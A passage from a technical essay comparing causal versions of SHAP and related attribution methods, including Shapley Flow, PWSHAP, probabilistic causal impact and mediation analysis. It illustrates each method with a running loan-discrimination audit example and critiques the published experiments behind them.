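All of these methods require the analyst to supply causal knowledge. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Peter-Clark algorithm to try to infer this knowledge from the data. The algorithm first links every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent given some set of the others, then uses the pattern of independence to infer the direction of some of the remaining links.

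In the loan example, the algorithm would link race, debt and refusal to one another but would not find the direction of any link, because each pair is associated and remains so when the third variable is known. The auditor would have to add that debt can't cause race. The algorithm also assumes no hidden common causes, which is hard to defend in lending.

Causal SHAP then calculates scores with a causal value function. It also estimates each feature's total effect on the outcome, multiplies each score by that feature's share of the summed absolute effects, and rescales the results to add up to the prediction minus the average. This seems to count causal strength twice, since the value function already reflects it. In the loan example, if the estimated effects matched the model's, they would be 12 for race and 20 for debt. The adjustment would then change race's score from 4 to about 2.7 and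 debt's from 10 to about 11.3, moving race's score further from race's total contribution of 6.

The result can also depend on units, because W is an effect per unit of a feature. If the auditor coded high debt as 100 instead of 1, W for debt would fall to 0.2 and race would get about 13.4 of the 14 points. Standardizing the features first would avoid this particular problem.

A more serious concern for a discrimination audit is that Causal SHAP gives a score of zero to any feature with no causal path to the outcome, even if the model uses it. Ng and colleagues present this as an advantage. In their simulated lung-cancer data, smoking and stress raise the risk, while coffee drinking is only correlated with it. Causal SHAP gives coffee a score of zero, while two methods that assume independent features give it about 1.8 and 2.0. But those nonzero scores suggest that the trained model does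 use coffee. If a lender's model penalized race although race had no effect on default, Causal SHAP could give race a score of zero, and the auditor could miss the penalty.

Ng and colleagues' accuracy tests don't show whether Causal SHAP divides credit properly between causes and mediators. In a second simulation, diet and sleep affect heart-disease risk only through body mass index, but the comparison leaves out body mass index. The benchmark scores, which are ordinary SHAP scores calculated on a reduced set of features, are 0.55 for diet and 3.64 for sleep. The Causal SHAP scores are 0.24 and 2.24. Causal SHAP came closer to the benchmark overall than the other five methods, but these two scores are still well below it.

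They also tested the method on two medical datasets by adding features to a model in order of their scores and measuring how well the model predicted. On data about irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP and conditional SHAP both scored 0.859, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On colorectal cancer data, Causal SHAP scored 0.627 and the best competing method scored 0.626. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs. A method can also do well on this test by ranking predictive features highly, whether or not they are causes.

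### When the graph is wrong

In the loan example, errors in the graph shift credit from race to debt:

| Graph the auditor uses | Causal score of race | Causal score of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Race affects debt (correct) | 4 | 10 |
| No link | 2 | 12 |
| Debt affects race | 1.5 | 12.5 |

Michiels and colleagues tested such errors on a larger scale, using their own method instead of Shapley values. Causal integrated gradients moves the inputs gradually from a baseline to their actual values and tracks how each change passes along the causal graph. The test used simulated gene activity, and the task was to find the genes that drive a cell's development. A score of 100 means a perfect ranking and 0 means a random one. With the correct graph the method scored 97.8. Errors in the links among the driving genes had these effects:

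| Error | 25% of links | 50% of links | 75% of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| Links removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Links reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

Reversed links harmed the results most, and added links harmed them very little. Michiels and colleagues suggest that the method learns a weight close to zero for an added link because the data contain no dependence for that link to explain.

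This tolerance may not hold in an audit. If race and debt have a common cause, they are dependent in the data, and an auditor who wrongly draws an arrow from race to debt will attribute to race an indirect effect it doesn't have. With asymmetric Shapley values, even an arrow of zero strength can change the scores, because it rules out some orderings of the features.

Missing variables are another source of error. Michiels and colleagues compared the indirect parts of their scores with those calculated from the true equations. The median error was about 29% when the graph included all the causes, and rose to between 74% and 79% when they removed one of a feature's two causes. Lending records rarely include everything that affects an applicant's debt, so an auditor should expect errors of this kind.

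## Attribution to edges and paths instead of features

A single SHAP score for debt can't show how much of debt's contribution came from race. Wang and colleagues propose Shapley Flow, which assigns credit to the edges of the causal graph instead of to the features. This splits debt's contribution into the part that comes from race and the part that comes from other sources.

### Messages along the arrows

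Shapley Flow compares an applicant with one background applicant, or with several in turn. Every variable starts at its background value. Each arrow carries the current value of a cause to an effect. The method then recalculates the effect and passes the new value on. Once all the updates have gone through, every variable has the value of the applicant under study.

Race alone doesn't determine debt, so the graph also needs a node for debt's other causes, which Wang and colleagues call a noise node. Suppose that

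M = 0.2 + 0.4A + N

where N stands for the other causes. For the applicant with A = 1 and high debt, N is 0.4. With all applicants as background, one run of the method goes like this:

1. Race sends its value to the model. The average prediction rises from 15% to 17%.
2. Race sends its value to debt. The average of M rises from 0.4 to 0.6, debt passes this on to the model, and the prediction rises to 21%.
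3. The other causes send their value to debt. M rises to 1, debt passes this on too, and the prediction reaches 29%.

Every arrow on a message's route to the model gets credit for the change that the message produces:

| Arrow | Credit in points |
|---|---|
| Race to model | 2 |
| Race to debt | 4 |
| Other causes to debt | 8 |
| Debt to model | 12 |

The arrow from race to the model carries the direct part of race's contribution, and the arrow from race to debt carries the indirect part. If the background consists only of applicants with A = 0, they carry 4 and 8 points, which equal the direct and indirect effects. Debt receives 4 + 8 points and passes on 12. In every graph, the credit flowing into a mediator equals the credit flowing out, hence the method's name.

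An analyst can get a total for each feature by adding up its outgoing arrows. This gives 6 points for race and 12 for debt, and both totals include the 4 indirect points. Sun and colleagues treat this double counting as a violation of efficiency. The violation is deliberate, since Shapley Flow requires the credit to add up only across a cut through the graph.

### Boundaries and depth-first orders

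Such a cut, or explanation boundary, separates the original causes from what the analyst treats as the model. If the boundary lies just in front of the trained model, the arrows from race and debt cross it and carry 2 and 12 points, which are the marginal SHAP scores. If it lies further back, so that the model includes the process that determines debt, three arrows cross it. The arrow from race to the trained model carries 2 points, the arrow from race to debt carries 4, and the arrow from the other causes of debt carries 8. Race then gets 6 points and the other causes of debt get 8, as in the race-first order. The total is 14 for both boundaries.

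Some arrows, such as the one from race to the model here, cross more than one boundary. The boundary-consistency axiom requires such an arrow to get the same credit at every boundary it crosses. Wang and colleagues prove that only Shapley Flow satisfies this axiom together with linearity, efficiency at every boundary, and zero credit for an arrow that never changes the output.

To satisfy boundary consistency, the method uses only depth-first orders, in which the effects of each message reach the output before the next message is sent. Suppose that debt also lowers a credit score and that the model uses both. If race's message to the model could be sent after debt's but before the credit score's, the credit assigned to race would depend on a state in which the model had the new debt value but the old credit score. That state would not exist in a coarser diagram that showed debt, credit score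 and model as one box, so the credit assigned to race could change just because someone drew the diagram in more detail. Wang and colleagues construct a case in which unrestricted orders give the same arrow positive credit at one boundary and none at another.

The loan example has four depth-first runs, because either race or the other causes can come first, and the two messages from race can go in either order. Shapley Flow averages over all these runs. With the equation above, all four give the same credits.

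Boundary consistency solves a problem that causal Shapley values have with chains. Wang and colleagues tested a chain of four identical features in which the model uses only the last. Marginal SHAP credits only the last feature and asymmetric Shapley values credit only the first, while Shapley Flow gives full credit to every arrow along the chain. With Shapley Flow, an auditor who recorded more steps between race and debt would not shrink race's share.

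### Tests on linear models and on survival data

Wang and colleagues first checked the method on linear models, where they could calculate the right answers. They used a synthetic dataset, with ten variables in a random graph, and a US nutrition survey with 18 measurements on 9,932 people, for which they drew the causal graph themselves. They defined a feature's direct effect as its coefficient times its distance from the background value. Their "indirect" effect is the change in the output when an intervention moves the feature to the person's actual value. This includes the direct path, so in the loan example it would be 6 points for race, not 4.

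The mean absolute errors over 1,000 test cases were:

| Method | Direct, nutrition | Direct, synthetic | Indirect, nutrition | Indirect, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Wang and colleagues call this a sanity check, and it is only that. When the model and all the relations between features are linear, an arrow's credit is a coefficient times a change in value, whatever the order of the messages, so a single run gives the exact answer. The correct values also come from the same graph and equations that Shapley Flow uses, so its zero errors show that the algorithm handles a given graph correctly, but they don't show that the graph for the nutrition data is right. The errors of the other methods are more informative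 because they show that conditional SHAP misses both kinds of effect even in the simplest setting.

In a tree model that predicts the risk of death, conditional SHAP made age look protective for a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old background person, although older people in the data die sooner. Age scored −0.26 with conditional SHAP, 0.10 with marginal SHAP and 0.16 with asymmetric Shapley values. The negative score comes from the orders that reveal age late. This person's serum magnesium is typical of somebody older than 40, so once magnesium is known, the expected age is too high. Revealing the true age then lowers the predicted risk, and conditional SHAP attributes the reduction to age. This is the reverse term from the loan example, and here it is large enough to change the sign of the score.

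In the same data, Wang and colleagues compared a white person of 42 with a Black person of 35. Race raised the predicted risk by 0.04 according to conditional SHAP, but lowered it by 0.06 according to marginal SHAP and by 0.24 according to asymmetric Shapley values. Shapley Flow attributes the additional reduction to arrows from race to blood pressure, serum magnesium and blood protein. Such a breakdown could be useful to an auditor if the arrows were right, but Wang and colleagues say that they drew the graph from limited knowledge and that the real relation between race and these measurements is far more complex.

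### A complete graph and an equation for every variable

Causal Shapley values can work with a rough causal order of groups of features, but Shapley Flow needs every arrow in the causal graph and a way to calculate each variable from its causes. For the nutrition data, Wang and colleagues trained a separate tree model for each variable that has causes in the graph. They leave open whether the method could work with a partial graph.

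Errors in the causal graph or in the models of its variables can make the attributions wrong. As with causal Shapley values, an auditor who wrongly draws an arrow from race to debt will find an indirect contribution, here 4 points, where there is none. If the auditor's model of debt puts the difference between the groups at 30 percentage points instead of 40, the arrow from race to debt will receive 3 points and the arrow from the other causes will receive 9. Debt will still receive 12 points in total, so checking that the credits add up will not reveal the error.

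High debt is a yes-or-no feature, but the equation for debt used above gives it an impossible value of 1.4 when A changes from 0 to 1 for a background applicant with high debt. For yes-or-no features, Wang and colleagues instead use a random number between 0 and 1 as the noise. Here debt would be high if the number fell below the applicant's probability of high debt, which is 0.2 for A = 0 and 0.6 for A = 1. An applicant with A = 1 and high debt must have a number below 0.6, so the method averages the credits over many numbers in that range.

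This changes the answer, even though the graph and the data are the same:

| How race and other causes combine to determine debt | Race to debt | Other causes to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Group rate plus a remainder | 4 | 8 |
| One random number, whatever the applicant's race | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| A separate random number for each value of A | 6 | 6 |

If the message from race goes first, the arrow from race to debt gets 4 points in every row. If the messages from the other causes go first, the credit depends on whether this applicant, who has high debt, would also have had it with A = 0. The probability of that is one in three in the second row and one in five in the third. No dataset can show whether it is true for this applicant, because nobody is observed with both values of A. The arrow from race to the model gets 2 points in every case, so the uncertainty affects only the indirect part.

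DAG-SHAP, the method of Sun and colleagues, avoids this choice. When the arrow from race to debt becomes active, the method draws debt from its distribution among people with A = 1, so it needs no assumption about what the same person's debt would otherwise have been. For the loan applicant, it gives 2 points to the arrow from race to the model, 4 to the arrow from race to debt, and 8 to the arrow from debt to the model. The last figure is 8 rather than 12 because an arrow into debt must become active before the arrow out of it. The total is 14 points, with 6 for race's two arrows and 8 for debt's.

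Without noise nodes in the graph, Shapley Flow treats a mediator as only passing on the effects of other features, with no contribution of its own. Sun and colleagues criticize it for this, but Wang and colleagues add noise nodes to solve that problem. DAG-SHAP's advantage over the race-first order is more convincing. It lets the direct arrow from race come after the arrow from debt, so race can get credit for how it combines with the applicant's actual debt.

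In the earlier model, high debt adds 20 points when A = 0 and 30 points when A = 1, and race doesn't affect debt. Putting race first still lowered race's score from 3.5 to 2. DAG-SHAP lowers it only to 3, but that still means an arrow from race to debt changes race's score even when the arrow has zero strength.

### Splitting the score for race by path

An auditor who cares mainly about race may not need credits for every arrow. Ter-Minassian, Clivio and colleagues (2023), in *PWSHAP*, start from the conditional score of one chosen feature with two possible values and look for the paths behind it. Let S be the features already known. The effect of race given S is

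v(S and A = 1) − v(S and A = 0)

with the conditional value function. The amount that race adds to S is this effect multiplied by A − P(A = 1 | S), which measures how surprising the applicant's race is once S is known.

For the applicant with A = 1 and high debt, the effect of race is 21 − 9 = 12 points when debt is unknown and 29 − 25 = 4 points when it is known. Multiplying these effects by their weights, 1 − 0.5 and 1 − 0.75, gives 6 points and 1 point, which average to race's conditional score of 3.5. Dividing the 6 points and 1 point by the weights recovers the total effect of 12 and the direct effect of 4, which are easier to interpret than the score.

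The method then defines the path-wise effect through a feature as the effect of race given all the other features, minus its effect given all of them except that one. For debt this is 4 − 12 = −8 points, which has the same size as the indirect effect but the opposite sign. Ter-Minassian and colleagues describe a path as active once its feature is known, but knowing a mediator blocks the path through it. The sign is also reversed in their college admissions example, where applicants of one sex are less likely to choose a certain department. If that department raises the chance of admission, the usual indirect effect for that sex is negative, but the path-wise effect is positive.

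If race and debt interact, the path-wise effect combines interaction with mediation. Adding the term 0.10AM to the loan model gives −4 for an applicant with high debt and −14 for one with low debt.

PWSHAP assumes that the chosen feature is a cause of the outcome and that the graph is compatible with the statistical independences in the data. It also needs people of both races at every combination of the other features. The directions of the arrows affect how the result is interpreted but not how it is calculated. Ter-Minassian and colleagues regard this as a strength, because experts with different causal beliefs can use the same numbers. But the result is −8 whether race affects debt or a common cause affects both, so the calculation cannot show whether race has an indirect effect.

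One experiment in *PWSHAP* simulates admissions, with exam results and choice of department as possible mediators of the effect of sex. When only department was a mediator, the average path-wise effects were 0.715 for department and 0.059 for exam results, in standard deviations of the outcome. The indirect part of the causal Shapley values was 0.091 in that case and 0.089 when both features were mediators, so it barely indicated which paths mattered. These results suggest that the method can find mediators, but they can't show the reversed sign because the figures are absolute values.

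The method can also assign an effect to a path that doesn't exist. If exam results influence the choice of department but don't depend on sex, they don't mediate the effect of sex, but their average path-wise effect is still nonzero. This happens because sex and exam results are associated among people in the same department, and the conditional value function includes that association. Ter-Minassian and colleagues give an alternative definition that avoids the error but doesn't fit the method's other uses. The same problem would arise with income and debt in lending.

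Their example from census data is a 38-year-old white, divorced manager whom the model gives a 53% chance of having a high income. The path-wise effect of race through marital status was 36 percentage points, while the direct and indirect parts of the causal Shapley value were both below half a point. The true effects are unknown, and the 36 points could come from either an interaction between race and marital status or mediation.

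One experiment does favor conditional methods over marginal SHAP. Ter-Minassian and colleagues built a model that used sex for realistic applicants but not for unrealistic combinations of features. Marginal SHAP runs the model on both kinds of input, so its scores for sex fell between those of an openly unfair model and a fair one. The conditional scores matched those of the unfair model. A lender could exploit this weakness of marginal SHAP to pass an audit. However, the path-wise effect through department differed from its theoretical value even for the openly unfair model, probably because department nearly determined sex in these data and the method had to divide by weights close to zero.

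### What a variable adds to what it inherits

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) instead measures what a variable adds to what it inherits from its causes. Suppose that a delay to train A delays train B, which in turn delays train C. B's intrinsic contribution is how much earlier C would have arrived if B had added nothing to the delay it inherited from A. This differs from how much earlier C would have arrived if B had been on time.

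Janzing and colleagues measure it by rewriting the outcome as a function of the noise terms alone, one for each variable. They then calculate how much knowing a given noise term reduces uncertainty in the outcome, measured, for example, by its variance. This reduction can depend on which other terms are already known, so they use the Shapley formula to average over all orders in which the terms could become known. The result describes variation across a population, not the prediction for one applicant.

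In the loan example, the variance of the predictions is 116, in squared percentage points. Race has no causes in the graph, so it serves as its own noise term. Knowing race alone reduces the variance by 36, to 80. If debt's noise term is a single random number, knowing only that number leaves a variance of 60, and also knowing race removes that 60. The intrinsic contribution of race is the average of 36 and 60, which is 48, or 41% of the total. The other 59% belongs to debt.

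An auditor can use race's intrinsic contribution to measure how much of the variation in predicted refusals originates with race, by whatever route. It doesn't separate the direct path from the one through debt. It also can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether race raises or lowers the risk of refusal. If race fully determined debt, debt's intrinsic contribution would be zero, whereas causal Shapley values would still attribute part of the prediction to debt. But an auditor who left race out of the graph would count all the variation that debt gets from race as part of debt's intrinsic contribution.

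The measure also depends on the equations behind the graph. If the equations use a separate random number for each value of A, the intrinsic contribution of race rises from 41% to 48% of the variance, although the data and the arrows are the same. Janzing and colleagues defend this kind of dependence with the example of an encrypted message, which has no statistical relation to the original text without the key, even though the original clearly contributed to it. This defense works when somebody could in principle look up the key. An auditor has no comparable way to find out what an applicant's debt would have been with a different race, and so has no empirical basis for choosing between 41% and 48%.

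## Explaining one applicant's refusal

The methods so far explain a model's prediction for an applicant. If the lender then refuses her, she will probably ask why, and the lender may have a legal duty to answer. Why she was refused is a question of actual causation, which concerns which facts caused one particular outcome rather than what tends to cause such outcomes. Urbaniak and colleagues use the example of an imaginary bank to argue that SHAP can give the wrong answer.

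### A bank that checks only men's credit

In the simplest version, the Old Boys' Club Bank checks a man's credit and lends to him if it is good. It refuses every woman without checking her credit. Alice is a woman with bad credit, and the bank refuses her. Her gender seems to be the reason, because the bank never looked at her credit.

The but-for test doesn't identify Alice's sex as the cause of her refusal, because if she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still refused her. The bank would also have refused her as a woman with good credit. Philosophers call this preemption. In a standard example, one person poisons a man, and another stabs him to death before the poison takes effect. The stabbing caused his death even though the poison would have killed him otherwise.

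The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's definition of actual causation handles such cases by changing a candidate cause while holding some other facts at their actual values. Suppose we hold fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check. If she had been a man and still had not failed one, the bank would have lent to her, so her gender is a cause of the refusal. Better credit would not have helped her, whether or not we hold that fact fixed, so her credit is not a cause.

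SHAP can't make this distinction. Suppose that half of the applicants are men, half have good credit, and gender and credit are unrelated. The bank lends only to men with good credit, so Alice, a woman with bad credit, has a 100% risk of refusal, compared with an average of 75%. SHAP gives her gender and her credit 12.5 points each, as the symmetry axiom requires. A second bank could check everybody's credit first and then refuse the women who passed. It would make the same decisions, but it would have refused Alice because of her credit. No method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can tell the two banks apart.

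This also applies to some measures based on actual causation. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) describes a responsibility score that can treat a classifier as a black box. A feature that is a cause gets 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other features one has to change before changing this feature changes the output. If gender and credit are the only features, each gets ½ for Alice, because changing either one changes the output only once the other has been changed.

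### Scores for Alice and Bob

Urbaniak and colleagues mainly use a version with some chance in it. The bank checks a random 20% of women and 90% of men, and refuses everyone it doesn't check. Applicants with bad credit always fail the check. The bank then lends at these rates:

| | Passed the check | Failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 90% | 0% |
| Men | 100% | 5% |

Before the bank decides whom to check, a woman has an 18% chance of a loan with good credit and no chance with bad credit. A man has a 90% chance with good credit and a 4.5% chance with bad credit. The average of these four chances is 28.1%.

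Bob is a man with bad credit whom the bank checked and refused. These are the SHAP scores for the probability of refusal, where 0.107 means 10.7 percentage points:

| | Gender | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.107 | 0.174 |
| Bob | −0.107 | 0.343 |

Marginal SHAP, conditional SHAP and causal Shapley values all agree here, because gender and credit are independent.

Urbaniak and colleagues object that Alice's credit outranks her gender, although the bank never looked at her credit. In this version of the example, the bank probably didn't look at it, but because the bank refuses every woman with bad credit, whether or not it checks, there is a 20% chance that it checked Alice and she failed.

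Whether the ranking is wrong also depends on the question. If Alice wants to know what would have improved her chance most, the answer is good credit, which would have raised it from zero to 18%. Being a man would have raised it only to 4.5%. Urbaniak and colleagues find that standard measures of causal effect also rank credit first, and they count this as a failure of those measures too.

They also object that gender's score has the same magnitude for both applicants, although gender mattered more to Alice's refusal than to Bob's. This objection is weaker because they overlook the signs of the scores, which correctly show that being a woman raised Alice's predicted risk and being a man lowered Bob's. The magnitudes match only because half of the applicants are women. If a fifth were women, the scores for gender would be 0.171 for Alice and −0.043 for Bob.

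### Adding the failed check as an input

Urbaniak and colleagues find that giving SHAP a third input, which records whether the applicant failed a check, doesn't fix the ranking. Nobody with good credit can fail the check, so the model has no defined output for that combination. Their version of marginal SHAP draws credit and the check result independently of each other, which produces the impossible combination and leaves the scores undefined for both applicants.

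For Alice, this problem comes from how they draw the unknown features. If the analyst takes both values from the same applicant in the data, as marginal SHAP can, the impossible combination never arises in her calculation. But her credit still comes first under every version:

| Version | Gender | Credit | Failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, values from the same applicant | 0.096 | 0.180 | 0.006 |
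| Conditional | 0.113 | 0.197 | −0.028 |
| Causal | 0.097 | 0.176 | 0.007 |

The causal scores are from Urbaniak and colleagues, and the others follow from the same model.

Marginal SHAP and causal Shapley values are both undefined for Bob. When only his failed check is known, both methods draw his credit, which the check doesn't affect, from all applicants. Half of them have good credit, which never occurs with a failed check. Conditional SHAP avoids this problem by drawing only from applicants who failed the check, all of whom have bad credit. It gives Bob −0.072 for gender, 0.158 for credit and 0.146 for the failed check.

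A trained model usually returns an output even for an impossible applicant, so SHAP software would produce scores for Bob instead of an error.

### Probabilistic causal impact

Urbaniak and colleagues propose a method called probabilistic causal impact, or PCI, which applies Halpern's idea of holding facts fixed to models that involve chance. To score Alice's gender, the analyst repeats these steps many times:

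1. Draw the chance events, such as whether the bank would check Alice as a woman and whether it would check her as a man.
2. Choose at random whether to change gender, credit or both. In half of the draws, also hold the check result ("failed" or "did not fail") at its actual value.
3. Run the model once with the chosen features at their actual values and once with them changed.
4. Count the draw if the first run ends in refusal and the second in a loan. A draw that doesn't change gender counts as zero.

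For Alice, the first run always ends in refusal. Her chance of a loan in the second run is:

| What changes | Check result free to change | Check result held |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4.5% | 71% |
| Credit | 18% | 0% |
| Both | 90% | 71% |

Each of the six cases has the same weight. Adding the cases that change gender and dividing by six gives a score of 0.394 for gender, and the same calculation gives 0.298 for credit. The published scores also rank gender above credit, but they are lower, at 0.263 and 0.199, because the paper's worked calculation multiplies twice by the two-thirds chance that a draw includes the feature. The paper's definition multiplies by it only once.

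If the analyst never holds the check result fixed, credit ranks first, with published scores of 0.240 against 0.210. The ranking changes once the analyst holds the result fixed in about 16% of draws. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that a bad choice of such settings can change which variable ranks first, with no warning in the output.

Gender ranks first because of the 71% in the top row. Nearly all of that figure comes from the case of a man with bad credit whom the bank checks but who does not fail, which the bank's own rules make impossible. PCI can also evaluate applicants with good credit and a failed check, the combination that left SHAP undefined, because the bank's equations give a lending rate for anyone who fails, whatever their credit. Using impossible cases isn't an error, since Halpern's approach deliberately holds fixed some facts that the change would have altered. But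 because PCI uses them too, impossible cases are not in themselves a reason to prefer it to SHAP.

The bank's records would help explain Alice's refusal more than the choice of method would. If they show that the bank did not check her, her PCI scores become 0.445 for gender and 0.292 for credit. If they show that she failed a check, the scores become 0.192 for gender and 0.325 for credit, which puts credit first.

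PCI can also give a positive score to something that made no difference. In a puzzle about a desert traveler, one enemy poisons his water and another empties his canteen. Urbaniak and colleagues consider a version in which the dose is usually too weak to kill and the traveler dies of thirst. The enemy who emptied the canteen scores ½, but the poisoner scores ⅛, even if his dose could not have killed. Urbaniak and colleagues explain that the ⅛ comes from draws in which the other enemy did not act and reflects no responsibility for the death.

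### The requirements behind the comparison

Urbaniak and colleagues judge each method by seven requirements for the bank example. Four are that gender and credit each have a nonzero score for both applicants. The other three are that gender outranks credit for Alice, credit outranks gender for Bob, and gender matters more for Alice than for Bob. PCI meets all seven requirements, and SHAP fails two.

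They chose these requirements themselves, although the distinction between active and preempted causes comes from earlier work. Some of the requirements are debatable. For example, they hold Bob's gender partly responsible for his refusal because being a man probably got him the check that he failed, even though a woman with bad credit would have had no chance of a loan at all.

In another example from Urbaniak and colleagues, a signal affects the outcome only through a mediator. Conditional SHAP and causal Shapley values give the signal and the mediator 0.25 each. Urbaniak and colleagues require the mediator to score higher, but they call this "a convention rather than a law of responsibility" and say that the opposite order would be equally principled. In lending, their convention would rank debt above race whenever race affected decisions only through debt. An auditor looking for the origin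 of a disparity might reasonably prefer the opposite order.

They also fault SHAP for giving credit to an effect when a model uses that effect to predict its cause. The criticism is fair if the scores are supposed to measure causes in the world. But a model that predicts a disease from a symptom relies on the symptom, so an explanation of the model's output should include the symptom.

PCI also needs much more information than SHAP. The analyst must supply a full causal model, with an equation for every variable and a distribution for the chance events. If the model is wrong, the scores will be wrong too, and the analyst can't detect the error from the scores. The bank example avoids this difficulty because the bank is invented. In a test on a working property-valuation model, PCI spread responsibility across many variables, while SHAP concentrated it on a few late ones. Nobody knows the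 right answer for that model, so the test shows only that the calculation is feasible.

### Explaining a prediction and assigning responsibility

A defender of SHAP can reply that it is meant to explain why a prediction differs from the average, not to assign responsibility for a decision. Urbaniak and colleagues partly accept this. They agree that when every variable in their chain is at its average, all the SHAP scores should be zero, because there is no difference to explain. PCI still gives the signal and the mediator positive scores, since changing either would change the outcome.

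The reply seems right for Alice. If the bank checks one woman with bad credit and not another, SHAP still gives them the same scores, because they have the same gender, credit and predicted risk. Whether the bank later checks them is not part of the prediction.

However, people do read SHAP scores as measures of responsibility. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) takes high scores for race or age as a sign that these features played a substantial role in the decision. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) calls SHAP a popular measure of responsibility in machine learning, but adds that it fails a condition such measures should naturally meet.

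SHAP scores are also unreliable as advice about what to change. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts x₁ − x₂² for a person whose x₂ is 4. The SHAP score for x₂ is −3 if x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, and +12 if it is spread evenly between 2 and 8. The sign of the score reflects only how the person compares with the population, and raising x₂ would lower this person's prediction in both cases.

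### Bounds on the answer for one person

PCI gives a single number because the causal model specifies what would have happened to the same person in other circumstances. The bank model, for instance, assumes that if the bank would check someone as a woman, it would also check that person as a man. Data on how often the bank checks each group can't confirm this assumption.

In *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records*, Zhou and Sun (2026) instead calculate the full range of answers consistent with the data. Their method requires a causal graph without hidden common causes and a complete record of the person's values.

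Suppose that the lender in the loan example refuses applicants at the predicted rates and has refused an applicant with A = 1 and high debt. With A = 0, she would have had at least a 60% chance of getting the loan. Among applicants with A = 1, 60% have high debt, compared with 20% of those with A = 0, so the chance that she would still have had high debt is at most 0.2/0.6, or a third. The chance that the lender would still have refused her is at most 0.25/0.29, or 86%, if her debt were still high, and at most 0.05/0.29, or 17%, if it were low. Together, these limits give at most a 40% chance that she would still have been refused.

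The same method gives ranges for the direct and indirect parts:

| Part of the effect on this refusal | Range the data allow | If neither A = 1 nor high debt ever helps |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 60% to 100% | 60% |
| Direct, with debt still high | 14% to 100% | 14% |
| Indirect, through debt | −17% to 86% | 46% |

The last column assumes that A = 1 never lowers anyone's debt or risk of refusal, and that high debt never lowers anyone's risk. Under that assumption, most of the effect on this refusal runs through debt. Without it, the data don't show whether the direct or the indirect part is larger. These percentages are for people the lender has already refused, so they can't be compared with the 4 and 8 points by which race changes the average prediction.

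Bounds can sometimes show which cause mattered more. Zhou and Sun simulate a reactor that shuts down after a cooling fault and an abnormal feed mixture. The probability that repairing the cooling would have prevented the severe shutdown is between 67% and 97%, compared with between 12% and 22% for correcting the feed. The cooling fault therefore mattered more in every model consistent with the data. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) finds in simulations that information about a mediator can narrow such ranges.

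Real data may do very little to answer the question. Zhou and Sun also analyze a US health survey of 5,530 adults, asking what would have prevented a severe hypertension outcome in people with a particular history. Only 42 participants had that history. For physical inactivity, the estimated range was 1% to 100%, or 0% to 100% after allowing for sampling error. For heart disease, it was 51% to 97%, or 17% to 100% after the same allowance. A lender would face the same problem with an unusual applicant.

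## Mediation analysis of a lending gap, compared with SHAP

An auditor who can run a lender's model can find the direct effect of race on its output by changing only the race code. Many auditors and researchers have only records of who applied and whom the lender refused. Mediation analysis estimates direct and indirect effects from such records. Unlike SHAP, it measures effects on lenders' actual decisions, but it needs much stronger assumptions.

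### From records to effects

Let Y be 1 if the lender refuses an applicant. If nothing unrecorded affects more than one of race, debt and refusal, the analyst can calculate the effects of race from refusal rates:

direct effect = Σ_m [ P(Y = 1 | A = 1, m) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0, m) ] × P(m | A = 0)

indirect effect = Σ_m P(Y = 1 | A = 1, m) × [ P(m | A = 1) − P(m | A = 0) ]

The first formula compares the two groups' refusal rates at each level of debt m and weights the differences by how common each level is when A = 0. The second keeps the refusal rates of applicants with A = 1 and changes only how common each level of debt is. If the lender refused applicants at the rates in the loan example, the formulas would give 4 and 8 points. When the records contain other background variables, the analyst makes the same comparisons among applicants with the same values of those variables, then averages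 the results.

The arithmetic is one of the two standard ways to divide a group gap, so it works on any data, but it gives natural effects only under further assumptions. *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* (2017) explains the usual ones, called sequential ignorability, in two parts. First, given the recorded background variables, race must share no hidden cause with the mediator or the outcome. Second, among people of the same race and recorded background, the mediator and the outcome must share no hidden cause. *Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding* (2018) adds that race must not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome, even a measured one.

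The last condition almost never holds in research on social inequality. *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* points out that socioeconomic circumstances affect nearly every part of life and so will affect most confounders. In lending, for example, race may affect income, and income affects both debt and the lender's decision.

### A hidden cause of debt and refusal

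A variation on the loan example shows how much damage one hidden cause can do. Suppose that half of each racial group has suffered some hardship, such as a period of illness, that the records don't mention but the loan officer knows about. Hardship raises the chance of high debt by 40 percentage points. The chance of high debt is then 0 or 40% for applicants with A = 0, and 40% or 80% for those with A = 1, so the group rates are still 20% and 60%. The lender refuses applicants with probability

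0.05 + 0.04A + 0.20M + 0.24H

where H is 1 for an applicant with hardship. Race therefore has a direct effect of 4 points and an indirect effect of 8, as before. The analyst, who can't see H, finds these refusal rates:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Share with hardship, A = 0 | 37.5% | 100% |
| Share with hardship, A = 1 | 25% | 67% |
| Refusal rate, A = 0 | 14% | 49% |
| Refusal rate, A = 1 | 15% | 45% |

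Everyone with A = 0 and high debt has suffered hardship, but a third of those with A = 1 and high debt have not. Hardship is also more common when A = 0 among people with low debt. Comparing people with equal debt therefore hides the penalty for race. The difference in refusal rates is 1 point at low debt and −4 points at high debt. Low debt gets 80% of the weight, so the estimated direct effect is exactly zero.

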